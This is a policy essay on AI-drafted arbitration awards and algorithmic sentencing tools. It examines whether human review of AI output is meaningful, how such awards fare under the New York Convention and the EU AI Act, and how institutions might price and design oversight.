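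*Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience*, a survey released in September 2026 by the American Arbitration Association and the legal research company Jus Mundi, found that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI reported significantly greater trust in it than those who don't. Experience may reassure people, or people who distrust AI may avoid using it. The survey did not measure whether the trust was deserved, and a reviewer who has stopped checking AI output would presumably also report high trust.

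In March 2026, the American Arbitration Association (2026) launched the Resolution Simulator, which applies the AI Arbitrator's reasoning to one party's submissions and returns a simulated, non-binding decision. The AAA recommends it for assessing risk and developing legal strategy. It complicates human review slightly, because a claimant could presumably revise a submission until the simulated result improved, then file it in a real case. This is not improper, since lawyers have always tried to anticipate how an arbitrator thinks. But the AI Arbitrator might then rate the submission unusually favorably, and the human arbitrator would have to notice if the evidence behind it was weak.

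### Private services and private chatbots

A Canadian service gives the human a smaller role, at least according to its public description. ADR Chambers (2026), a dispute resolution company in Toronto, launched aiADR in August for disputes over small sums. The software identifies the issues, makes findings of fact and law, and reaches a decision. A human arbitrator then reviews the award to confirm that the reasoning is sound before the company releases it. Parties pay a fixed fee, and the process takes less than two months.

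The AAA's arbitrator can edit the issues before the analysis and rewrite the award afterwards. ADR Chambers mentions a human only at the end, and gives that person a narrower task. Sound reasoning can still lead to a wrong result if the facts are wrong. The award against the subcontractor would pass a check of its reasoning, because it follows that a claim fails if the contract required notice and nobody gave it. ADR Chambers may also expect its reviewers to read the file, but its announcement doesn't mention this.

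A service with no human reviewer would be cheaper still. The Resolution Simulator comes close to this, which is acceptable because its output is not binding. Parties using the AI Arbitrator can also agree at the start that the award will be only advisory. A binding award with no human signatory would face the legal difficulties described below.

Arbitrators can also use a chatbot without telling the parties, who then have not consented to its use. In April 2025, John LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to set aside an award in favour of Valve, the video game company, alleging that the arbitrator had outsourced the decision to AI (*LaPaglia v. Valve*). The evidence was circumstantial. He claimed that the award included facts that neither side had presented, and that the arbitrator had told the parties about using ChatGPT for another piece of writing. His lawyers had also asked ChatGPT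 whether a passage looked machine-written, which is very weak evidence. The outcome of the petition is unclear, so the case does not establish whether such a claim can succeed.

Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes a Canadian decision, apparently the first of its kind, that set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too much on AI. The article raises the questions of how much reliance is too much and how anyone could detect it if the award contained no invented authorities. The AAA's system removes the second difficulty because everyone knows that a machine wrote the draft, but the parties still don't know what the arbitrator did with it.

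### Guidance on delegation and disclosure

Most arbitration rules don't mention AI. Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026) finds no express provisions on AI in the rules of the London, Singapore and International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) institutions or the UN's trade law commission. Bolado (2026) reported in December, in *ICC AI Protocol Seeks To Preserve Arbitrators' Authority*, that the ICC would soon publish an AI framework. A member of the ICC's task force said the framework would allow AI tools for efficiency while keeping the decision with the arbitrator.

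A 2025 guideline from the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (CIArb), a professional body based in London, states that arbitrators should not hand over their decision-making to AI and that they remain fully responsible for the award when they use an AI tool. It also encourages arbitrators to consult the parties before using AI themselves.

A tribunal may order disclosure of a party's use of AI if that use could affect the evidence, the outcome or a duty that a party owes. Otherwise, arbitrators should not interfere with private use where the local courts generally allow it. As a professional guideline, the document has no legal force of its own, so parties who want its provisions to bind them would be wise to adopt the template agreement or template procedural order that comes with it.

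The AAA's separate guidance of March 2025 covers arbitrators who choose their own tools. Mondaq reports that they must check AI output against primary sources, keep complete control over the decision, and disclose their use of generative AI when it materially affects the process or the reasoning.

The AI Arbitrator is hard to fit into this guidance. It easily meets the disclosure requirement, because the parties asked for the system by name. The guidance on delegation fits less well, because it assumes that an arbitrator decides the case with some help, whereas here the software reaches a preliminary decision and the arbitrator reviews it. Akin notes that the system goes further than the tools for which institutions had already issued guidance. The requirement to check against primary sources carries over easily. The AAA's rules for AI-led cases currently contain no express duty to read the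 submissions, and adding this requirement would create one.

### Whether the award stands

An arbitrator's mandate is personal. The parties appoint someone for that person's judgement, so the arbitrator can't pass the decision to a colleague or an assistant without the parties' consent. Under the AAA's rules, the parties consent to some delegation by accepting a preliminary decision by the AI, on the basis that a human arbitrator will review it, revise it as needed and validate it. They haven't agreed to an arbitrator who signs without reading. Akin concludes that the parties' consent reduces the risk of a claim that the tribunal exceeded its powers.

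Some national laws also require a human arbitrator. In France, only a natural person can act as arbitrator in a domestic case, and Spain's arbitration law also provides for natural persons. The U.S. Federal Arbitration Act uses the word "arbitrator" without defining it. An AAA award has a human signatory, so it appears to meet a human-arbitrator requirement. A court could still ask whether the signatory decided anything, just as the EU's Court of Justice did not treat the lender's formal decision as conclusive in *SCHUFA*.

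When a party seeks to enforce an award in another country, the courts there usually apply the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty on enforcing foreign awards. Article V lists the grounds on which a court may refuse enforcement, four of which matter most here.

| Ground in Article V | Possible objection to an AI-drafted award | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid agreement, V(1)(a) | A party never validly agreed to the AI process | Both parties opted in on the platform |
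| Party unable to present its case, V(1)(b) | The summary dropped an argument and the arbitrator never read the original | The party had a chance to correct the summary |
| Tribunal or procedure not as agreed, V(1)(d) | The parties agreed to human review, but the arbitrator only signed | The party can't see the draft or question the arbitrator |
| Public policy, V(2)(b) | The enforcing country objects to machine decisions | A human issued the award |

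The objection about procedure looks like the most promising of these because it relies on the AAA's own description of what the arbitrator will do, but it is very hard to prove. The losing party never sees the draft, so it can't compare it with the award. The parties agree not to call the arbitrator or the AAA's staff to testify. They can request case documents, but the AAA decides which are confidential. Unless a court orders more disclosure than the rules allow, a party whose arbitrator approved the draft in four minutes has no evidence to support this objection.

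Akin raises a further argument from Article I(2), under which the Convention covers awards "made by arbitrators". A party could claim that a machine made this award. The Convention's drafters were not thinking about software in 1958, and the argument seems weaker than the others as long as a human can change the draft and issues the final award. It would be much stronger against a service with no reviewer.

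Public policy varies by country and is hard to predict. Er thinks a challenge on this ground is plausible if the institution fails to disclose how far the AI was involved and what data it was trained on. Akin advises parties to consider at the outset where they may need to enforce an award, and to check those countries' laws on AI. For a dispute between two companies in Ohio, the Convention will seldom matter, and the narrow American grounds for setting an award aside will apply.

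The high-risk category in the EU's AI Act also covers arbitration, though the preamble limits this to proceedings with legal effects for the parties. A binding award has such effects. The Act can apply to a provider outside the EU if people use the system's output there, so the AAA might be covered in a case involving a German supplier, but not in one between the two Ohio companies.

From December 2027, such a system will need the human oversight that the Act requires for other high-risk uses. It is less clear whether the AAA or the individual arbitrator would count as the deployer, which must provide that oversight. The AAA runs the platform and trains the arbitrators, so it is the more natural candidate. A breach would not automatically invalidate an award, but a losing party in Europe would probably cite it on public policy grounds.

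### Whether informed parties may choose a machine

Parties to an arbitration can already choose an engineer instead of a lawyer as arbitrator, do without a hearing, and accept a decision whose legal errors no court will correct, so it isn't obvious why two companies can't also accept a machine's decision.

Cost makes the argument stronger. A builder owed $15,000 may never bring a claim because ordinary arbitration would consume most of the money. The National Law Review includes such disputes among those the system could make worth arbitrating. The builder's alternative to an AI-drafted award is probably a poor settlement or no decision at all. An AI-drafted award could be worth $2,500 to the builder even if it were somewhat more likely to be wrong.

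The argument assumes that the parties know what they are choosing and are free to refuse it. This is often not the case, because American businesses routinely put arbitration clauses in consumer and employment contracts, which few people negotiate. The National Law Review's *Mass Arbitration Is Not Slowing Down* (2026) reports that the AAA received about 280,000 individual demands in mass arbitrations in 2024 and just under 105,000 in 2025. In these cases, lawyers file hundreds or thousands of similar claims against one business, often because the clause forbids a class action. A business that pays a filing fee for each claim would have an obvious interest in a cheaper procedure.

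The AAA doesn't currently advertise the AI Arbitrator for consumer or employment cases, and respondents can refuse it, so this objection mostly concerns how other companies, or the AAA later, might use such a system. It does apply to a small subcontractor who signs a main contractor's standard terms and finds an AI arbitration clause on page 30. Requiring a new agreement after the dispute arises, as the AAA's procedure appears to do, is a good answer to most of the objection. This requirement also helps explain why the system had no awards in its first four months.

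At present, even two well-advised companies can read the rules but can't learn how often arbitrators change the drafts or how often the drafts are wrong, so they choose partly on the AAA's reputation. That may be good enough for a dispute over $15,000, since people also choose human arbitrators on reputation, usually without any data on their error rates. Unlike those arbitrators, however, the AAA is selling a specific form of human review and can measure it.

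Courts review arbitral awards narrowly, and parties who choose arbitration accept the risk that a mistake will go uncorrected. It would be odd to allow a full appeal of AI-drafted awards but not of bad awards that humans write on their own. But the case for leaving awards alone rests partly on the assumption that the person chosen to decide the dispute considered it. If a party can't find out whether that happened, there is less reason to hold it to the award. The AAA could fix this without opening awards to appeal, for instance by having arbitrators certify that they read the submissions and by letting a court see the draft and the edits when a party has specific grounds for doubt.

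The remaining objection is that the state should insist on a human decision because it uses force to carry out the result of a private choice. A winning party can ask a court to confirm the award and then have officials seize the loser's money. But enforcement does not seem to require a human decision, because courts also enforce settlements that no neutral person has reviewed and confirm awards that contain legal errors. They generally require a real agreement and a fair procedure. An award drafted by software can meet both requirements, provided that the parties receive the human review they agreed to.

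Gorer worries about a two-tier system in which large disputes get extensive human deliberation and small ones get a machine's draft. Small claims have long received less procedure than large ones, and few people object to a small claims court that hears a case in half an hour. It would be more troubling if the cheaper tier also had weaker review and nobody measured it, because the parties in small disputes are the least likely to have a lawyer who would notice an error in the draft's account of an exhibit.

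## Choosing how much human review a class of cases needs

A court or arbitral institution that knows how well its reviewers perform still has to decide how much review to pay for. A prison sentence and a dispute over a builder's invoice need different amounts, partly because review serves different purposes in the two cases.

### Giving the reviewer a purpose

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) observe in *Humans in the Loop* that policymakers often put a person into an automated process without saying what that person should do. They list nine possible purposes. The person may correct errors, take over or stop the system in an emergency, give reasons that make the decision legitimate, protect the dignity of those affected, or bear responsibility. The person may also represent human values (or merely prove that somebody was involved), slow the process down, preserve a human job, or help people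 use the system.

Crootof and colleagues think human roles can work if each is designed for its purpose. An arbitrator who is there to correct errors needs the exhibits and enough time to read them. A judge who is there out of respect for the defendant has to listen to him, even when nothing he says will change the sentence. Stating the purpose also lets an assessor check whether the reviewer achieves it. Without a stated purpose, a court can defend a reviewer who misses errors by saying that the reviewer provides legitimacy, and one who never meets the defendant by saying that the reviewer catches errors.

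The list doesn't guarantee that a person can do the job. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to find benefit fraud. It sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that people often didn't check, and took money from their wages and tax refunds if they didn't reply. An audit later found that 93% of its fully automated fraud findings were wrong, as were 44% of the findings a person had reviewed. No court should tolerate even the lower error rate. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, so the gap doesn't measure what the reviewers contributed.

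Responsibility is the easiest purpose of human review to get wrong. In 2017 the American destroyer *John S. McCain* hit another ship, and ten sailors died. The captain had put an unreliable navigation system into manual mode, not knowing that this removed safeguards. The crew then lost track of which station was steering, partly because the on-screen notice was so small. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and later installed a modified version of the system on other destroyers. A judge who signs a flawed draft could likewise become the obvious person to blame for a design that somebody else chose.

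### Seven ways to arrange the review

**The judge decides first.** Asking people for a preliminary decision before they see an algorithm's suggestion can improve the result, according to experiments cited by Green (2021) in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. The judge still has to do most of the work of an unaided decision, so the software can save time on drafting but not much on reading or deciding. This arrangement fails when a hurried judge enters a token answer just to see the suggestion.

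**The reviewer gives reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing.** Many systems ask for reasons only from people who disagree. Nevada planned to have AI draft rulings on unemployment benefit appeals, and hoped to cut the time for each from three hours to five minutes. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes how a referee who agrees with the draft would just sign it, while one who disagrees would have to revise it and the agency would then investigate the discrepancy. A tired referee is likely to prefer signing. Requiring reasons for either decision would add a few minutes per case and remove some of that imbalance, but people soon learn a stock phrase. A better form would ask for something the reviewer can only get from the file, such as the exhibit that most helps the losing side.

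**A second person reviews the case.** This roughly doubles the cost of review, and it fails if the second reviewer relies on the same summary as the first. A court can save money by sending the second reviewer only a selection of files, including some where the first reviewer agreed with the machine.

**Auditors examine a sample.** An auditor decides closed cases again from the file, without seeing the machine's draft, and compares the results. If 5% of outputs are wrong and the auditor recognises every error, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If only one output in 200 is wrong, the same sample will probably contain no errors. Audits are cheap and good at finding common faults, but they help people whose cases weren't sampled only if somebody follows up the faults they reveal.

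One option is for a human to rehear the whole case on request. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to regulating the systems in advance. Rehearing cases on request sensibly spends money mainly on those in dispute. But Green points out that people must ask for help after the decision has harmed them, and that many won't know they can or won't have the means. A defendant may also fear a longer sentence the second time.

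**An outside body approves the tool before use.** The body can find faults that a judge couldn't see in one defendant's file. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, analysed the public data on COMPAS scores and found racial bias that COMPAS-type models made worse. They also found that correcting for the bias didn't necessarily make predictions less accurate in the sense that matters, because the arrest records used to measure accuracy are biased too. Approval costs money and takes months, and it doesn't work if the court installs a different version from the one the body tested, which is roughly what happened with OxRec.

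**The court uses no machine.** This avoids the machine's errors but not the judges' own. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined about 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. In similar cases, magistrates matched their own earlier decisions 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. Some of that disagreement may be justified. When the researchers checked a sample of decisions that no simple formula could explain, each involved a recording error, charges from outside the county, or a detail that the judge had mentioned but the database lacked. Even so, a court that demands consistency from a tool has reason to measure it in its judges too.

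### The claim to a human decision

Some people would reject a machine's decision even if the machine were more accurate than any judge. This view is most persuasive in criminal sentencing, because a sentence blames the offender as well as setting the punishment. It seems reasonable that blame should come from a person who understands what it means to do wrong, can listen to an explanation, and has to answer for the judgment. Solove and Matsumi (2023) similarly argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that decisions about people raise emotional and moral considerations that a simple contrast between flawed humans and better machines leaves out.

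*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) examines the possible grounds for such a right and finds none strong enough to support it in general.

He begins with accuracy. American courts promise each person a process with an acceptable error rate over many cases, not a correct decision. If a machine makes fewer errors than people, accuracy is a reason to use it.

Huq then considers the person's wish to take part. The right to a lawyer is one of the law's clearest protections of participation, but he thinks it mostly protects a defendant's choice of who speaks for them, rather than personal involvement for its own sake.

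Huq discusses individual treatment using the example of a laptop that shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out of the room, can reasonably guess that the screen is blue, while a friend who walks past can see that it is. A risk score resembles the owner's guess, and many people feel that punishment should depend on something more like what the friend saw. Huq accepts that the difference may matter for deterrence and blame. But he replies that deterrence is the state's concern, and that the state mostly uses machine learning to predict what people will do rather than to establish what they did. Human judges also rely on generalisations.

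Finally, he considers wider effects, such as the power these systems give governments and large companies. He shares the worry but doubts that individuals could correct the imbalance by each demanding a human decision. He instead suggests "a right to a well-calibrated machine decision", meaning at least that the tool doesn't rely on flawed training data and meets the industry's usual standards.

Huq's case against a general right to a human decision is strong, but he concedes several points to defenders of human sentencing. He accepts that machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical component, which include many of the questions courts decide, and that they may be unsuitable when a decision's main purpose is to allocate blame. On his account, a machine could plausibly predict reoffending for a sentencing judge, but it couldn't decide what the offender deserves. In a footnote, he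 also admits that he may have no complete answer to the legal theorist T.R.S. Allan, who holds that the law can claim a citizen's allegiance only if it lets the citizen take part as a moral equal. Huq doesn't find Allan's view convincing, but someone who does can reasonably still believe in the right.

Public opinion is a less secure basis for a right to a human decision, because it can change. Shany (2023), who studies how advocates have justified new human rights, includes broad political support among the usual grounds, along with moral claims and an analysis of the problem. But The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that people who now prefer human decisions may in time ask for AI ones. Such a change wouldn't matter if the right depends on what defendants deserve from the state.

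Anyone who believes in a right to a human decision should especially object to nominal oversight. A judge who signs a machine's sentence without considering it hasn't given the defendant a human decision, even if the sentence is correct. Huq concludes that the right would mean something only if a person exercised judgment after the machine had classified the individual, because otherwise the programmer's involvement would satisfy it.

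### Justifying the tool and its oversight first

Green would start with the institution. He argues that people mostly can't provide the protection that human oversight policies promise, and that the promise makes it easier to adopt a bad tool and blame someone junior when it fails.

He bases the first claim on studies in which people were poor at recognising when an algorithm was wrong. Explanations often didn't help, and sometimes made people trust bad advice more. The task itself is nearly paradoxical, because an agency adopts a tool that predicts better than its staff and then asks the same staff to spot the tool's bad predictions.

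A case in Detroit illustrates the second claim. Police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and insisted that facial recognition hadn't failed, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but they weren't the ones who had chosen to buy the system.

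Green makes a similar point about *Loomis*. A risk score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and a court has no reason to look at a score that may never change a sentence. The Wisconsin court tried to use the score to improve sentences without letting it change them, and relied on the judge's discretion to remove the conflict.

Under his proposal, an agency must first justify the tool in a written report, with evidence that people can oversee it as the agency intends. Developers would test it on lay people in a laboratory and then on practitioners. The agency would publish the report and get approval through a process open to the public, then keep monitoring the tool after launch. How much the tool may do depends on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision requires. A trustworthy tool could largely take over a decision that needs little discretion. People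 should decide alone if the tool is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion. In mixed cases, they should also decide alone unless careful research shows that the tool helps them.

Green's evidence about overrides is more mixed than his conclusion suggests. He acknowledges a study in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania caught many of an algorithm's errors, and the judges in Dane County's randomised trial evidently corrected more errors than they introduced. Much of the remaining evidence comes from experiments with lay people. This uncertainty is still a good reason to accept his proposal, because an agency that believes its reviewers are better than average can test them before anyone's liberty depends on their decisions.

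A more practical objection is that agencies might leave bad human decisions in place while they collect evidence. Green replies that an agency that turns down an algorithm can still improve the status quo in other ways. That is true, but it may be of little help to a court with a two-year backlog.

Green disagrees with Crootof and colleagues less than it first appears. Both think institutions put people into automated systems carelessly, but Crootof and colleagues are more hopeful about what careful design can achieve and more interested in purposes other than accuracy. An institution could follow both by stating the reviewer's purpose and then proving, before launch, that reviewers can fulfil it.

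### Machine decisions with a real appeal

A more radical proposal is to let the machine decide small disputes, with human review for anyone who objects. *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In* (Crootof, 2019) reported that an Estonian team was designing such a system for claims of up to €7,000, with appeals to a human judge. This was a plan, and the report doesn't show that any court ever worked this way.

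The best argument for the proposal is that it directs human attention to the cases where someone wants it. A judge who hears only the 10% of cases in which a party objects can hear them properly, while checking every draft quickly may help nobody. The proposal is also more honest than a system in which a person signs everything and reads little. But it depends on a real appeal, which means that the losing party must know a machine decided the case, be able to afford the appeal, and get a judge who starts from the evidence. The court may also need to suspend the decision during the appeal, since a small business could fail while it waits for its money.

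Experiments that put language models in the judge's place give some idea of how they would decide cases. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 U.S. federal judges. Its four versions varied how sympathetic the defendant was and whether the lower court's decision fit precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy didn't, as had been the case with students. The judges had been influenced by sympathy but not by precedent. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model behave more like the judges, but none worked.

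It isn't obvious whether the model or the judges did better. A party with a strong contract claim and an unpleasant manner might prefer the model, while a defendant with a good case for mercy would probably want the judge. GPT-4o is also an old model, so the result is weak evidence of how a current one would decide. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary of the experiment, Posner and Saran conclude that AI should support judges rather than try to replicate them. Posner also argued in a public lecture that language models were unlikely to replace judges soon, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*.

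A newer experiment on sentencing, *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), compares models' sentences with the average of the sentences judges chose. Every model was closer to that average than the judges were, and the researchers suggest that well-prompted models can therefore sentence more accurately than judges.

That conclusion goes too far. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows the correct sentence, but they assume that a model that matches the judges' average better than individual judges do will also be closer to any plausible correct answer. Suppose the judges' average is 36 months and the right sentence is 24. A model that imposes 35 months is close to the average but 11 months too harsh, while a judge who imposes 26 months is far from the average but only 2 months too harsh. The experiment is good evidence that models can be consistent with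 ordinary practice, which has some value given how much judges vary. But if judges are generally too harsh, a model that copies their average will be too.

Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, dispute a related claim, that language models can make judging more objective by providing empirical evidence of what legal texts mean. In *AI-Judicial Simulation*, Akdemir, Lim and colleagues (2026) describe a less radical arrangement they call "simulated judgments", in which the model helps write the opinion while the judge keeps final control over the reasoning and responsibility for the result. The courts in Chubut disagreed on the same question of whether a judge really keeps that control.

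### What review is worth in a thousand awards

For disputes about money, an institution can estimate whether human review is worth its cost. Suppose it issues 1,000 AI-drafted awards a year, and 5% of the drafts are wrong. An arbitrator's review costs $300 per award, and each wrong award costs the parties $20,000. The arbitrators also introduce errors into 1% of the correct drafts.

With a catch rate of 60%, arbitrators correct 30 of the 50 wrong drafts and spoil 9.5 of the 950 sound ones. Their review avoids a net 20.5 errors, which is worth $410,000 and costs $300,000. With a catch rate of 30%, they correct 15 and still spoil 9.5, so the same $300,000 avoids only 5.5 errors, worth $110,000. Review breaks even at a catch rate of 49%, so an institution that has never measured its arbitrators' catch rate can't tell whether their review is worth the money.

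The same method works for rehearings on request. Suppose no arbitrator checks the drafts, but a losing party can have the case reheard for $1,500, which the institution pays. Losing parties request a rehearing in 10% of the cases where the draft was right. The rehearing corrects 80% of the wrong awards that reach it and makes 2% of the right ones wrong.

| Arrangement | Errors avoided, net | Value | Cost | Gain or loss |
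|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of every draft, 60% catch rate | 20.5 | $410,000 | $300,000 | +$110,000 |
| Review of every draft, 30% catch rate | 5.5 | $110,000 | $300,000 | −$190,000 |
| Rehearing on request, parties ask in half of wrong cases | 18.1 | $362,000 | $180,000 | +$182,000 |
| Rehearing on request, parties ask in a fifth of wrong cases | 6.1 | $122,000 | $157,500 | −$35,500 |

Neither arrangement is always better. Rehearing works well if the parties can recognise a bad award, which is more likely when they have lawyers and the reasons for the award are clear. If most parties can't, rehearing mainly helps people who would have complained anyway.

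The $20,000 cost per error is the least certain number here. When an award wrongly denies a builder $20,000, the other side keeps the money, so the two parties combined haven't lost it. The real cost comes from consequences such as a bankrupt subcontractor, a second lawsuit, or firms that stop trusting the process. If these came to only $5,000 per error, none of the four arrangements would pay for itself. An institution might still choose to review awards because the parties were promised accurate ones.

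### Why the sum is insufficient for prison

The same calculation doesn't work for deciding how much review a prison sentence needs. Someone would first have to put a price on a year of liberty, and any price that seemed high enough would justify almost unlimited review. It would also be hard to find a figure to use in place of the 5%, because so many sentences have no agreed right answer.

Errors in sentencing are also harder to undo. A company can get its money back with interest, but nobody can give a prisoner back the months served before a successful appeal, or the job and home lost in the meantime. The two companies also chose arbitration and could agree to do without a hearing, whereas the state brings the defendant to court against his will. The judge has a duty to hear him before deciding the sentence, and that duty would apply to every defendant even if hearings changed only one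 sentence in a hundred.

A court can still use the arithmetic, but only to compare arrangements that give the defendant a real hearing and a real decision. If it can afford either a second reader for every presentence report or a full check of the software, but not both, it should want to know which would prevent more wrong sentences.

### Applying the options

For documents-only disputes of about $20,000, and for prison sentences, a reasonable set of choices might look like this:

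| Option | Small arbitration | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Decide before seeing the output | In a random sample, to check the drafts | In every case where the court uses a tool, including by the officer or prosecutor who sees it first |
| Reasons for agreeing | A sentence on the loser's best exhibit | Full reasons that address the defendant's main arguments |
| Second reviewer | Only for unusual or flagged cases | For a sample of cases, working from the file |
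| Sampled audits | Regularly, with published error rates | Regularly, with separate results for different groups of defendants |
| Rehearing on request | Before another arbitrator, within a short deadline | An appeal court that can reconsider the sentence |
| Outside approval | Before launch and after major changes | The same, with public access to the evidence |
| No machine | If a party refuses, or the case turns on a witness's honesty | The default until research shows that the tool improves sentencing |

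The measures in the arbitration column cost much less, and most of them depend on the parties' agreement. Existing arbitration rules often make an award final, so the parties would have to provide for a rehearing in their contract. If an institution offers no rehearing, the first arbitrator's review matters more, and a low catch rate is harder to excuse.

The default in the prison column, following Green, is to use no machine. Sentencing needs a great deal of discretion, and current risk tools aren't accurate enough to justify using them by default. COMPAS predicts correctly about 65% of the time, roughly as often as people with no training in criminal justice, according to research that Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite. A court already required to use such a tool can't choose that default, but it can still have the judge decide before consulting the tool.

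### Findings that should stop the tool

Before an institution starts using a tool, it should decide what would make it stop and name someone with the authority to end its use. Once a court has reorganised its work around the tool, it can always find a reason to wait for another study before stopping.

A court should stop using a sentencing tool the day it finds a hidden fault that changes results. With OxRec, this took months. The court should also stop if the tool's errors fall more heavily on one group of defendants and nobody can show that a correction works. A simple test for a language model is to submit the same file several times with the facts in a different order. If the sentence or the winner changes, the model isn't fit to propose an outcome.

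Courts should drop some tools even though they do no measurable harm. If judges decide no better with a risk score than without it, the score takes up time and exposes defendants to faults that nobody has found yet. Saving work might justify keeping it, but then the court should give that as the reason and stop describing the score as an improvement in justice.

An arbitration institution should compare the system's error rate after human review with that of arbitrators who work alone on similar files. In the invented example, 2.95% of awards are wrong after review that catches 60% of errors, and 4.45% after review that catches 30%. If unaided arbitrators get 4% wrong, the first system is more accurate than they are and the second is less accurate. The institution should withdraw the second, or at least tell the parties that it is cheaper and slightly less accurate, and let them choose.

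Stopping the tool doesn't help the people it has already affected. The institution needs to keep the tool's inputs and outputs so that it can find the affected cases, tell the parties, and offer a rehearing where the error could have mattered. The search for cases of prisoners still serving a sentence should come before repairing the tool.
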